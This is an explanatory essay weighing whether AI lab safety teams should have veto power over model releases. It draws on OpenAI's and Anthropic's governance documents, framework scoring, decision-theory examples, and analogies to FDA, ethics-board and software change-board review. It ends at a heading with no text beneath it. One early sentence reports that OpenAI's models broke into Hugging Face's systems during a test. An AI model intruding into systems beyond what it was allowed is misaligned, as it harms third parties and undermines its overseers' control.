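# Arguments against giving AI lab safety teams veto power over releases

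## What a release veto is, and which AI labs have one

A release veto is a right to block or delay an AI model's release that the company's management cannot override on its own. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, employ staff who test those models for danger. Some people inside and outside the companies want those staff to have a veto, while others think it would do more harm than good. Much of the disagreement is about who would hold the veto and which decisions it would cover, and the companies differ on both points.

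### From training to release

Developers train a frontier model on a very large body of text and other data, then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. They test versions of it along the way. Employees then use the model for their own work, which is called internal deployment, before the company offers it to customers. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides this process into research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

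A veto over public release covers only the last of those gates. It would not have applied in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier check, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

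OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a detailed public account of a review. It is the company's safety framework, meaning its published rules on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what must be in place before release. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research itself, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches Critical if it opens a route to such harm that has no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before deployment, while Critical models also need them during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

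OpenAI staff first run automated evaluations on each model the framework covers and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, leaders from several parts of the company, who judge whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory work or outside testing. If the model has crossed one, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI's leadership receives the recommendation and makes the final decision.

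### Advice, approval, veto and override

People use "veto" and "advisory role" loosely, but anyone drafting a rule needs to distinguish them. A person or body with an advisory role must review a release and make a recommendation, and management then decides. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has an advisory role.

An approval right is stronger than a plain veto because the release cannot go ahead until the holder says yes. Under a plain veto, it goes ahead unless the holder objects. An approver with a backlog therefore holds up a launch by doing nothing, whereas the holder of a plain veto has to act and usually has to give a reason. Either one counts as a release veto only if management cannot overrule the holder's refusal. If the chief executive can ship the model anyway, the holder's role is advisory.

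An override is a decision by a higher body to release despite a veto. For example, a full board might be able to override one of its committees. A veto that can be overridden still counts as a veto as long as the overriding body is not management.

A company's management can choose to hold back a model even if no one has the right to force it to, so holding one back doesn't show that anyone has a veto. OpenAI, for example, wrote in its November post that it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until it met the company's safety standards.

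### Who could hold it

Most of the criticism targets the proposal to give the veto to an employee safety team. Its members ran the tests, so they know the model best, but they also work for the executives whose launch they would be blocking. Management sets the team's budget and can reorganise it, so the veto would depend on management's decisions about the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

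A named executive could also hold the veto. This makes it easier to see who is responsible for each decision, though the chief executive can normally dismiss that person. The last option is a committee of the board, whose members do not report to management but see less of the daily work and rely on the information staff give them.

Opponents mostly have in mind a team of specialists stopping their own employer's product, but the strongest power to block a release that any leading lab has put on record belongs to a board committee.

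### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee with authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

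The committee's power became firmer a year later, when OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Delaware's attorney general, who represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit under state law, did not object to the move and in return obtained commitments, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under these commitments, the committee stays with the nonprofit and can require mitigation measures, up to and including halting a model's release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

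Other commitments protect that power from management. The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

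By the definition above, this is a release veto, but it has weaknesses. The commitments require only that two nonprofit directors, including the chair, be off the corporation's board within a year, so most members of one board may also sit on the other. They name no body that can override the committee, but a board can ordinarily overrule or replace its own committees. Kolter also described the power more mildly than the legal text does. In an Associated Press interview carried in SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he spoke of an ability to "request delays" and declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release.

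The Safety Advisory Group, one level down, has no comparable right. Its members decide a few matters themselves, such as whether the framework covers a doubtful case, but OpenAI tells them to keep their recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Leadership can also decide without them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of twelve companies' safety frameworks, notes that clause.

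*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it designated its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, and the posts of 7 October to 9 November on its *Safety* newsroom page include no replacement. A separate document from May (OpenAI, 2026) explains how OpenAI's practices fit Californian and European law, and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI added that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, wording that does not guarantee that every review reaches either of them.

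### Anthropic's officer, and the other labs

Anthropic gave the power to a named executive. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose authority covers training as well as releases. Stelling and colleagues quote the officer's duties as including "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions" and note that the officer must see that the policy gets enough resources. Staff can report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and reports about the officer's own conduct can go to the board.

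That is an approval right on paper, but it is unclear whether it amounts to a release veto. The officer and the chief executive receive the capability and safeguards reports and reach their conclusions together, and the duties just quoted do not specify what happens if one wants to release and the other refuses. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer makes risky decisions or advises on and challenges them, a distinction that risk managers draw. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, also receive the reports, but receiving them does not in itself give either body the right to stop a release.

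All of this describes version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, and published a long explanation of the change. A director who wants to copy the officer's role should use the wording in version 3.

OpenAI's row in the table is based on the documents discussed above. The other five rows follow Stelling and colleagues and describe 2025 versions of those companies' documents. These documents change quickly. During the scoring, xAI and Google DeepMind both revised theirs and loosened some commitments, and Google DeepMind added a clause allowing it to weigh its risks against those of competitors.

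| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can halt or reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Safety and Security Committee; full board |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Staff and outsiders whom the company asks for feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody with a clear role; board and trust receive reports |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Outside experts, at the company's option | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", not specified | Nobody with a clear role |
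| Meta | Outside experts "where relevant" | A leadership team | Nobody with a clear role |
| Microsoft | A Chief Responsible AI Officer with loosely defined duties | Senior executives with delegated authority | Nobody with a clear role; internal audit applies |
| xAI (August 2025) | Nobody with a clear role | Vague protocol | Nobody with a clear role |

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria are divided into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for exemplary treatment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".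 One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For having an executive risk officer, Anthropic scored 75%, three companies scored 25% for something similar, and the other eight scored zero. Scores for having functions that can challenge management were little better. OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and the chipmaker NVIDIA each scored 50%, Anthropic and Meta 25%, and the other seven 10% or less. OpenAI would presumably have scored higher without the clause that lets leadership decide alone.

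The companies ranked differently on board oversight, where OpenAI and the Korean company Naver earned 90%, Anthropic 25%, and nobody else more than 10%. The two labs with the highest overall scores therefore rely on different checks, OpenAI on its board and Anthropic on an executive, and neither scored well on both. Ten of the twelve companies earned at least 50% for setting out how they decide to go ahead or stop, and companies have found it easier to write down a release procedure than to say who may contest the result.

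These figures are grades for published documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the safety document that its framework had led readers to expect. The percentages also rest on judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Still, a few points either way would not change the broad finding that, at most of these companies, an outsider reading the published rules cannot tell who, if anyone, could stop a launch that the chief executive wanted.

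### The objections

Opponents of giving safety teams a veto make four arguments. First, a team with a veto would use it too often, because its members would be blamed for a harmful model but get no credit for a useful one, and work would come to a standstill. Second, the team would impose its own narrow view of which risks matter on everyone who might have used the model. Third, users who couldn't get a model from a careful company would get a similar one from a less careful competitor, so the harm would move elsewhere and the benefit would be lost. Fourth, advice inside the company, together with outside regulation, would prevent the same dangerous releases with fewer drawbacks.

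## How to weigh wrongly blocked releases against wrongly allowed ones

Each of these objections rests on assumptions about how often a safety team would wrongly block a release, and how bad that would be compared with letting a dangerous model out. A false stop blocks or delays a release that would have done more good than harm, and a false pass allows one that does more harm than good. Reviewers work from incomplete evidence, so they will make both mistakes. If a team becomes stricter without becoming better informed, it will make fewer false passes but more false stops.

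### Two reviewers in series

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (*American Economic Review*, 1986), Sah and Stiglitz analysed how the arrangement of reviewers inside an organisation affects these mistakes. They modelled two reviewers who sometimes misjudge projects. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both reviewers accept it. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can accept a project even if the other rejects it.

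Suppose two reviewers each independently accept a project with probability *p*. If both must approve it (series), the project goes ahead with probability *p*². If either can approve it (parallel), the probability is 2*p* − *p*². For example, if each reviewer accepts 85% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, series approval lets through 72% of the good and 4% of the bad, while parallel approval lets through 98% and 36%. As long as the reviewers judge the same way under both arrangements, series approval always lets through fewer bad projects and blocks more good ones.

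The difference between the two formulas, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the probability that the reviewers disagree, so the choice of arrangement depends only on the projects that get one yes and one no. The organisation should require one yes if those projects are worth doing on average, and two (series approval) if they lose money. The case for series approval is stronger when bad projects are common or very costly.

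Under a safety veto, both management and the safety team must approve a release. Nobody proposes letting the safety team ship a model that management wants to hold back, so the alternative is management deciding alone. The veto therefore changes the outcome only for releases that management would ship and the safety team would not. It is worthwhile if those releases, taken together, would do more harm than good.

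Sah and Stiglitz also show that "go ahead unless somebody vetoes" has the same results as "go ahead only if everybody approves", provided communication takes no time or effort. Inside a company, communication does take time, as in the earlier example of an approver with a backlog.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and a director can replace them with better ones. A company considers 100 releases, of which 10 are harmful and 90 are good. Management stops 60% of the harmful releases and 5% of the good ones. Safety reviewers, judging independently of management, stop 80% of the harmful releases and 15% of the good ones.

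Out of every 100 candidate releases, 4 harmful and 85.5 good ones go out without a veto, compared with 0.8 harmful and about 72.7 good ones with it. The veto therefore blocks 3.2 harmful releases and 12.8 good ones, so it is worthwhile if a harmful release does more than about four times as much damage as losing a good one. The table, also based on 100 candidate releases, gives this break-even ratio for the base case and four variations.

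| Case | Harmful releases stopped | Good releases lost | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 3.2 | 12.8 | 4 |
| A false stop costs a quarter of a lost release | 3.2 | 12.8 delayed, equivalent to 3.2 lost | 1 |
| Reviewers catch only half of what management missed | 2 | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| Leadership follows half of the safety advice, at random | 1.6 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 1 candidate in 100 is harmful, instead of 10 | 0.32 | 14.1 | 44 |

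After a false stop, the company often fixes the problem and launches later, although opponents usually describe the product as lost. If the delay costs a quarter of what losing the release would cost, the ratio falls to about 1, meaning the veto is worthwhile if a harmful release would cost more than a good one is worth. For a model with a useful life of a year, that is a delay of roughly three months. A company whose reviews take longer loses this advantage.

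The base case favors the veto by assuming that reviewers judge independently. If management and the safety team read the same test results, they will tend to overlook the same dangers. The break-even ratio rises to 6.4 if the safety team catches only half of what management missed. Management may also become less careful once it knows that someone else will check. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers in series each apply a looser standard than reviewers whose acceptance is final. If management's catch rate fell from 60% to 40% because it relied on the veto, the break-even ratio would be about 4.6.

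If leadership follows half of the advice at random, the harm prevented and the good releases lost both halve, so the ratio stays at 4. A company that gains from an advisory team would then gain twice as much by giving it a veto, and one that loses would lose twice as much. The result changes if leadership can tell good advice from bad, for example by heeding 80% of the correct warnings and only 30% of the mistaken ones. Advice is then worthwhile if a harmful release is more than about 1.5 times as bad as losing a good one, but turning it into a veto is worthwhile only if a harmful release is more than 14 times as bad. Much of the case for an advisory role therefore depends on whether executives ignore mistaken warnings more often than correct ones.

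The share of candidates that are harmful affects the result more than anything else in the table. If it falls from 10 in 100 to 1 in 100, a veto by equally skilled reviewers is justified only at a ratio of 44 or more. A veto over every routine update is therefore much harder to defend than one over the few models with dangerous capabilities.

The example leaves out the possibility that competitors will offer something similar to a blocked model after a delay. Its 15% false-stop rate is also a guess, which the records of medical ethics boards and software change boards can help to check.

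### Several people who can each say no

Wrongly blocked releases add up quickly when more than one person holds a veto. If each holder independently blocks 15% of good releases, the probability that a good release gets through is 0.85 with one holder, 0.61 with three and 0.44 with five. Each new holder also has fewer harmful releases left to stop. In the worked example, a second holder as skilled as the first would stop another 0.64 harmful releases and another 10.9 good ones, which is worthwhile only if allowing a harmful release is more than 17 times as bad as blocking a good one. For a third holder, the threshold is about 72 times.

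Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when each of several people can take an action alone, it happens too often even if they all want what is best for everyone, because the person who most overestimates its value goes ahead. The idea comes from auctions, where the winner may have paid too much for an item that every other bidder valued less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any one person can spoil a plan, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Their example is the veto held by the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

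In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation of the errors below zero, a single person wrongly acts about 16% of the time, and at least one of four people does so about half the time. With vetoes, each person instead blocks a release if their estimate is below zero. If the release's true value were one standard deviation above zero, at least one of four well-meaning veto holders would wrongly block it about half the time.

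One remedy is for each veto holder, before objecting, to ask how good the release is likely to be given that everyone else who could block it has chosen not to. Under the simplest assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when two people are able to act, each should do so only if their estimate of the action's value is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. The equivalent rule for blocking is to object only when the release looks that much worse than neutral. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this reliably, and also suggest sharing information or taking a majority vote, which in their simulations came close to the best possible result.

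Voting also helps in the worked example. If three reviewers, each with the same error rates as before, block a release only when at least two agree, they let out about 0.4 harmful releases and 80.3 good ones. That beats a single reviewer on both counts and lowers the break-even ratio to about 1.4. The improvement depends on the three making different mistakes, which members of one team often won't do if they rely on the same evaluations. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, worked out the best committee size and the level of agreement to require. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, concluded that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually inefficient. Both results count against giving safety, legal, security and policy staff separate vetoes, but neither rules out a single veto that a small panel exercises by vote.

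Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that history would favour deferring to the group, since many advances came from people who acted when most of their contemporaries would have stopped them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, makes that doubt its main argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer that a tendency towards lone action can be useful where it offsets an opposing pressure. At a lab, revenue and competition create pressure to release, so one veto might correct that bias, but five separate vetoes would be more likely to overcorrect.

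### When a few harms could be catastrophic

The break-even ratio uses averages, which a few very large harms can dominate. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 harmful releases do no more damage than the loss of a good one, while the other does 1,000 times as much. The average harmful release then does about 11 times as much damage as the loss of a good one. The veto in the worked example is then clearly worthwhile, even though in 99 cases out of 100, stopping the harmful release would not have justified blocking the good ones. A record of mostly trivial blocks is therefore weak evidence against a veto meant to prevent rare disasters.

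This argument only works if reviewers can recognise the rare disaster. If they still catch 80% of ordinary harms but only 20% of catastrophic ones, then for every 100 candidates the veto prevents harm equal to about 11 lost good releases but blocks 12.8 good releases, which leaves the company worse off. This could happen with reviewers who are good at finding offensive outputs but poor at judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, even though they would look effective by a simple count of problems found.

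Irreversible harm strengthens the case for blocking. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is worse when an action cannot be undone. A company can release a blocked model later, and it can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers. But it cannot recover a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

Opponents of a veto fairly point out that anyone can justify any block by imagining a large enough disaster. A reviewer who cites a catastrophe should have to say roughly how likely it is, how the model would contribute to it, and why the tests support that view. The estimate also has to include large benefits, because a model that helps defenders find software flaws before attackers do may itself prevent a disaster. Blocking that model could then be the worst of the possible mistakes.

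### The same balance in drug approval

In the United States, a new drug needs approval from both a company that wants to sell it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before 1962, the FDA had up to 180 days to deny approval if the maker had not shown that the drug was safe. That year, Congress removed the deadline and also required proof that the drug worked. In the previous section's terms, Congress replaced something close to a plain veto with an approval right.

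Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs in the United States. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check whether a shrinking market explained the drop, Peltzman built a statistical model on data from before the law, using prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the law. In a rough comparison with Britain, which had not passed the law, American introductions fell from 1.13 times the British number in 1960–61 to 0.52 times in 1966–71.

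Peltzman looked for signs that the missing drugs had been useless, which would have made their loss unimportant, and found few. On his deliberately harsh reading, the American Medical Association's reviews cast doubt on 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of 94 from 1964–70, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Expert committees in Illinois and California, which listed the drugs that public assistance would pay for, were no more likely to include the newer ones. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same results. A veto that works like such a quota is the worst case. If the safety reviewers in the worked example blocked 15% of releases regardless of quality, the veto would be worthwhile only at a ratio above 21.

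Peltzman estimated that patients lost $300–400 million a year in value through reduced innovation, and that the law's overall effect was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs. But the paper deals with ineffective drugs and leaves safety to a separate study, and Peltzman calls his analysis "inadequate when applied to unusually harmful or beneficial drugs". He reports that the separate study found that such drugs made the loss larger. Thalidomide, the obvious example of an unusually harmful drug, caused birth defects in Europe, but the FDA had kept it off the American market under the old, weaker law.

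Later writers disputed how much anyone could conclude from such calculations. The political scientist Seidman described their "exceedingly chilly reception" among policymakers, and argued that the risks and benefits of drugs cannot be known precisely and depend on values that people may not share. Mezher (2017), in *Is FDA Too Slow?*, reported on an analysis in *The BMJ* that found critics of the FDA ignore the time companies take between finishing their trials and applying for approval. An audit of a safety veto would likewise need to separate the delay the veto causes from the time that would pass anyway between finishing a model and launching it. On the other side, *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent working paper, found unprecedented net benefits from the faster approval of vaccines in 2020.

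In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked how strict drug approval should be for each disease. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. Using data on how much harm each disease does in the United States, they put numbers on the harm of approving an ineffective drug with side effects and the harm of rejecting an effective one. They then looked for the trial size and approval threshold that minimized expected harm, both to patients in the trial and to those the decision would affect later.

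For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best threshold was 27.9%, about eleven times looser than the convention. The best threshold was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver, 8.1% for hypertensive heart disease, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the convention. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat's 2019 version in the *Journal of Econometrics* gave ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. A single standard was therefore too strict for some diseases and too lax for others, so a general complaint that the regulator is "too cautious" makes little sense.

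The FDA has since moved some way in this direction. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, on methods that combine trial results with earlier evidence. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports that a company and the FDA may agree to set a trial's standard of success without tying it to the usual false-approval rate. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, lists weighing benefits against risks as a permitted approach. The guidance is a non-binding draft, so it does not yet settle how the agency will treat such trials.

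Montazerhodjat and Lo also used their method in reverse. Given an approval threshold, they could work out how much worse the people who set it must have considered one kind of error than the other, assuming they set it correctly. A board can do the same with its own release rules. If it adopts a veto like the one in the worked example, it is assuming that allowing a harmful release is at least four times as bad as blocking a good one, and it can ask whether it believes that.

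The looser thresholds for approving drugs for deadly diseases do not carry over directly to AI. A patient with pancreatic cancer who takes an unproven drug bears most of the risk and would get most of the benefit. When a company releases a model that can help people attack computer systems, many of the victims will be people who never used it, and the harm from wrongly allowing the release includes their losses.

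## Whether veto bodies bring work to a standstill

The worked example assumed that safety reviewers would wrongly block a steady 15% of good releases. People who make the standstill objection expect that rate to climb, because reviewers are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful model than for refusing a useful one. If a reviewer approves a model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital, investigators will look for whoever signed. If the reviewer refuses a model that would have helped thousands of small firms repair their software, the owners of those firms never find out what they missed, so they don't complain. They argue that even an honest reviewer will therefore tend to refuse more often than the balance of harm and benefit justifies.

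The problem would also grow. Reviewers add a check after every incident because nobody wants to be the person who thought it unnecessary, and they never get an equally strong reason to remove one. Developers learn what gets approved and stop proposing anything that might be rejected, so some useful models never reach the reviewers and don't appear in their records.

Medical ethics boards in the United States have been able to refuse studies since the 1970s, so they are a good place to check whether veto power brings work to a standstill.

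### Ethics boards in medical research

An institutional review board is a committee that must approve research on people before it begins. The United States has about 2,300 of them, most at universities, according to Undark's *Institutional Ethics Committees Move Too Slowly, Critics Say*. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Review by institution*, university officials can reject a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has not. Boards can also suspend a study already under way if its subjects suffer unexpected serious harm, according to *Inadequate IRB records* from HHS, the federal health department. Middle Tennessee State University warns its researchers in *Appealing IRB Decision* that the board's decisions are final and that they must not contact university executives about a refusal. The boards' veto is stronger than any power a leading AI company has clearly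 given its safety staff.

The boards' history fits the objection well. In 1998, a congressional subcommittee investigated whether overworked boards were failing to protect research subjects, and federal regulators then halted thousands of studies over the next few years. Undark describes one case in which a genetics researcher sent participants a questionnaire about their family history, and one participant's father complained that he had never agreed to the use of his genetic information. The government shut down that study and more than a thousand others, some of which had little or nothing to do with genetics. Greg Koski, who took charge of the federal oversight office in 2000, later wrote that the suspensions had created a "climate of fear" and made boards cautious in ways that delayed research without better protecting anyone. The physician Simon Whitney argues in his book *From Oversight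 to Overkill* that boards have kept adding requirements ever since.

The best-known attempt to measure the harm from slowing research concerns a trial called ISIS-2. Between 1985 and 1987, it enrolled about 17,200 heart attack patients in 16 countries to test aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase. Treatment cut deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease over the next five weeks by 42%. British doctors could get consent by mentioning that the patient would be in a study, while American doctors had to give patients a form of about 1,750 words during their heart attacks. Britain enrolled 177 patients a month, compared with 12 in the United States, which had more than four times the population.

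In 2011, Whitney and Carl Schneider of the University of Michigan published a formula for turning such a delay into deaths:

Lives lost = eligible patients per month × fall in the risk of death × months of delay × rise in the share of patients treated

They estimated that 19,633 American patients a month were eligible for the treatment and that it lowered the risk of death by about 5.6 percentage points. The trial would have finished eight months sooner if the United States had enrolled as many patients a month as Britain. Doctors gave clot-dissolving drugs to fewer than 1% of patients before the trial and to 76% ten years later, an increase of about 75 percentage points. Multiplying these figures gave an estimate of 6,538 deaths from the delay of a single trial.

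That total depends heavily on its inputs. The trial would have finished about 20 months sooner if the United States had matched Britain's enrolment per head, but Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders, assumed a delay of only six months. Across the ranges that Whitney and Schneider discuss for each input, their formula gives from about 3,600 to about 20,000 deaths. They also chose a trial with an unusually large effect on a very common disease, and they acknowledged that few studies would produce figures like these.

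The Harvard board approved the trial with a four-page consent form, and the deaths resulted from the delay caused by the consent rules, not from any board's refusal. A safety team could similarly delay a model by approving it on conditions that take months to meet, so a count of refusals would understate the delay its review causes.

In 2007, Christie and colleagues estimated that delays from ethics review lead to about 60 cancer deaths a year in Australia. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by about 1% a year, or 360 people. Ethics review of one cancer trial had taken about two months, so they counted a sixth of a year's improvement as lives lost to review. This assumes that all the improvement comes from research that Australian boards delay, although some of it must come from research elsewhere or from other causes.

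A review of Whitney's book on the blog Astral Codex Ten went much further, claiming that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. Whitney and Schneider had declined to give any total for the system in their paper. Like Whitney, the reviewer mostly blames the lawyers, regulators and politicians around the boards rather than the board members. For an AI company, this suggests that reviewers grow timid when someone above them punishes them for approving something harmful but not for blocking or delaying something beneficial.

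### The reply to the lives-lost estimates

The fullest reply is Hunter's *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (2015), in the *Medical Journal of Australia*. One of his two main arguments is that critics confuse delay caused by the review process with delay caused by standards that researchers ought to meet anyway. Patients had a right to know that they were joining an experiment, whether or not a board required researchers to tell them, so much of the ISIS-2 delay came from obtaining informed consent. Only the time spent on paperwork and waiting counts against the boards.

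This argument applies well to AI. If a company's safety framework requires safeguards against cyberattacks before release, building them takes time whoever has the final say. The veto adds only the extra delay, such as the weeks a finished file waits in a queue or the time spent on tests run only to satisfy a reviewer. An opponent who blames the veto for all the time the safety programme takes makes the mistake that Hunter describes.

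Hunter also argues that counting delayed projects is misleading, because researchers work on something else while they wait and do roughly the same amount of research over the year. This argument is weaker for a release veto. Ethics boards review a study before most of the work begins, while a release veto applies to a model that the company has already paid to train. Staff can move on to the next model, but customers get nothing from the finished one until it launches. Most medical trials also fail to find a better treatment, so delaying those trials causes no deaths, whereas most new models are useful to somebody.

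Hunter cites actual waiting times from New South Wales in 2012, when applications spent an average of 77 days in review, with a range of 33 to 165. The committee had them for 45 of those days and the researchers for 32, presumably to make the changes it had asked for. The usual international target is 30 to 40 days with the committee. Hunter put the 77 days into Whitney and Schneider's formula and got 2,087 deaths, but this figure combines an Australian waiting time with American patient numbers, so it doesn't describe either country.

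A slow reviewer who approves nearly everything can lose an AI company more value than a quick one who refuses often. Suppose a model stays current for a year and a review delays every launch by 77 days. The 72.7 good releases that pass both reviewers in the worked example would lose about a fifth of their value, equivalent to about 15 releases, on top of the 12.8 that the reviewers block. The break-even ratio would rise from 4 to more than 8. If the review added only a week, the ratio would be about 4.4.

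How much users lose from a delay also depends on their alternatives. In Whitney and Schneider's formula, a delay does little harm if most patients already receive the treatment. Similarly, users lose little from a late model if a competitor's is almost as good. If no other model comes close, they lose more but have less reason to switch. A critic who says that a veto would both deprive users and send them to competitors therefore can't count the same user toward both claims.

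The benefits of ethics review are harder to count than its drawbacks. Hunter concedes that the evidence for them is weak, and the best he can cite is a study of committees' decision letters, which mostly identified minor harms. He also describes a study run in five countries, where only the New Zealand committee raised serious objections. Critics called that committee overzealous, but it might equally have been the only one to spot the risks, and nobody can tell which from the record. A company that blocks a model will often be in the same position, since it never sees what the model would have done.

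### Change boards in software

Better data exist for software companies, many of which require a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the development team, to approve changes to important systems. The 2019 *State of DevOps Report* by DORA, a Google research programme on how organisations build and release software, found that approval by an outside board or senior manager made software delivery worse. It found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with a lower rate of failed changes.

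DORA's explanation is that when approval takes a long time, teams save up their changes and ship them together. A large bundle is more likely to break something, and engineers then have more places to look for the fault. Managers respond by requiring more approvals, which makes the bundles larger still. DORA recommends review by colleagues while the work is in progress, with automated tests to catch errors early.

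The 2019 findings came from a survey that asked software workers about their own organisations. Such a survey can show that heavy approval and slow delivery go together, but it can't easily show which causes which. DORA itself warns that organisations often add approvals after their systems become unstable. If so, many companies with heavy approval would have had more failures to begin with, and review could look useless in the data even if it had helped.

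Engineers can usually reverse a bad software update within hours, so finding faults quickly after release works about as well as preventing them. They cannot reverse the publication of model weights or a cyberattack that a model has already helped someone carry out. DORA's advice also applies mainly to individual code changes. DORA still recommends that senior boards make decisions that weigh getting to market against business risk, and releasing a frontier model is such a decision.

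In February 2021, the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, published *Implementing technology change*, a review of more than a million changes that banks, insurers and other firms made to their live systems in 2019. The 23 firms in the main sample made nearly 68,000 changes that they classed as major, and 3.8% of those caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Change boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year.

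The FCA suggested that many boards were acting like air traffic controllers, scheduling changes without really testing whether they were safe. The average firm made about 3,000 major changes that year, or roughly a dozen every working day, which is too many for any committee to examine closely. Such a board doesn't bring work to a standstill, but it still makes people wait and gives the company little protection.

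A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that a board is careless. When fewer than one major change in 25 causes an incident, even a board with perfect foresight would approve almost everything. Developers may also prepare better because they know a board will review their work, or fix problems before the vote. Boards that never refused anything are harder to excuse, because the FCA counted 2,600 incidents from major changes, and some of those changes should have looked doubtful beforehand.

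The FCA's other results only partly support DORA's findings. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases did better, as DORA would predict. But firms with governance arrangements more than a year old also had proportionally fewer incidents, and firms that relied most on DevOps, the fast-release approach that DORA studies, had slightly more failures. The FCA drew no firm conclusion about DevOps because the sample was small, and the governance finding comes from the same sample.

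### The record of OpenAI's committee

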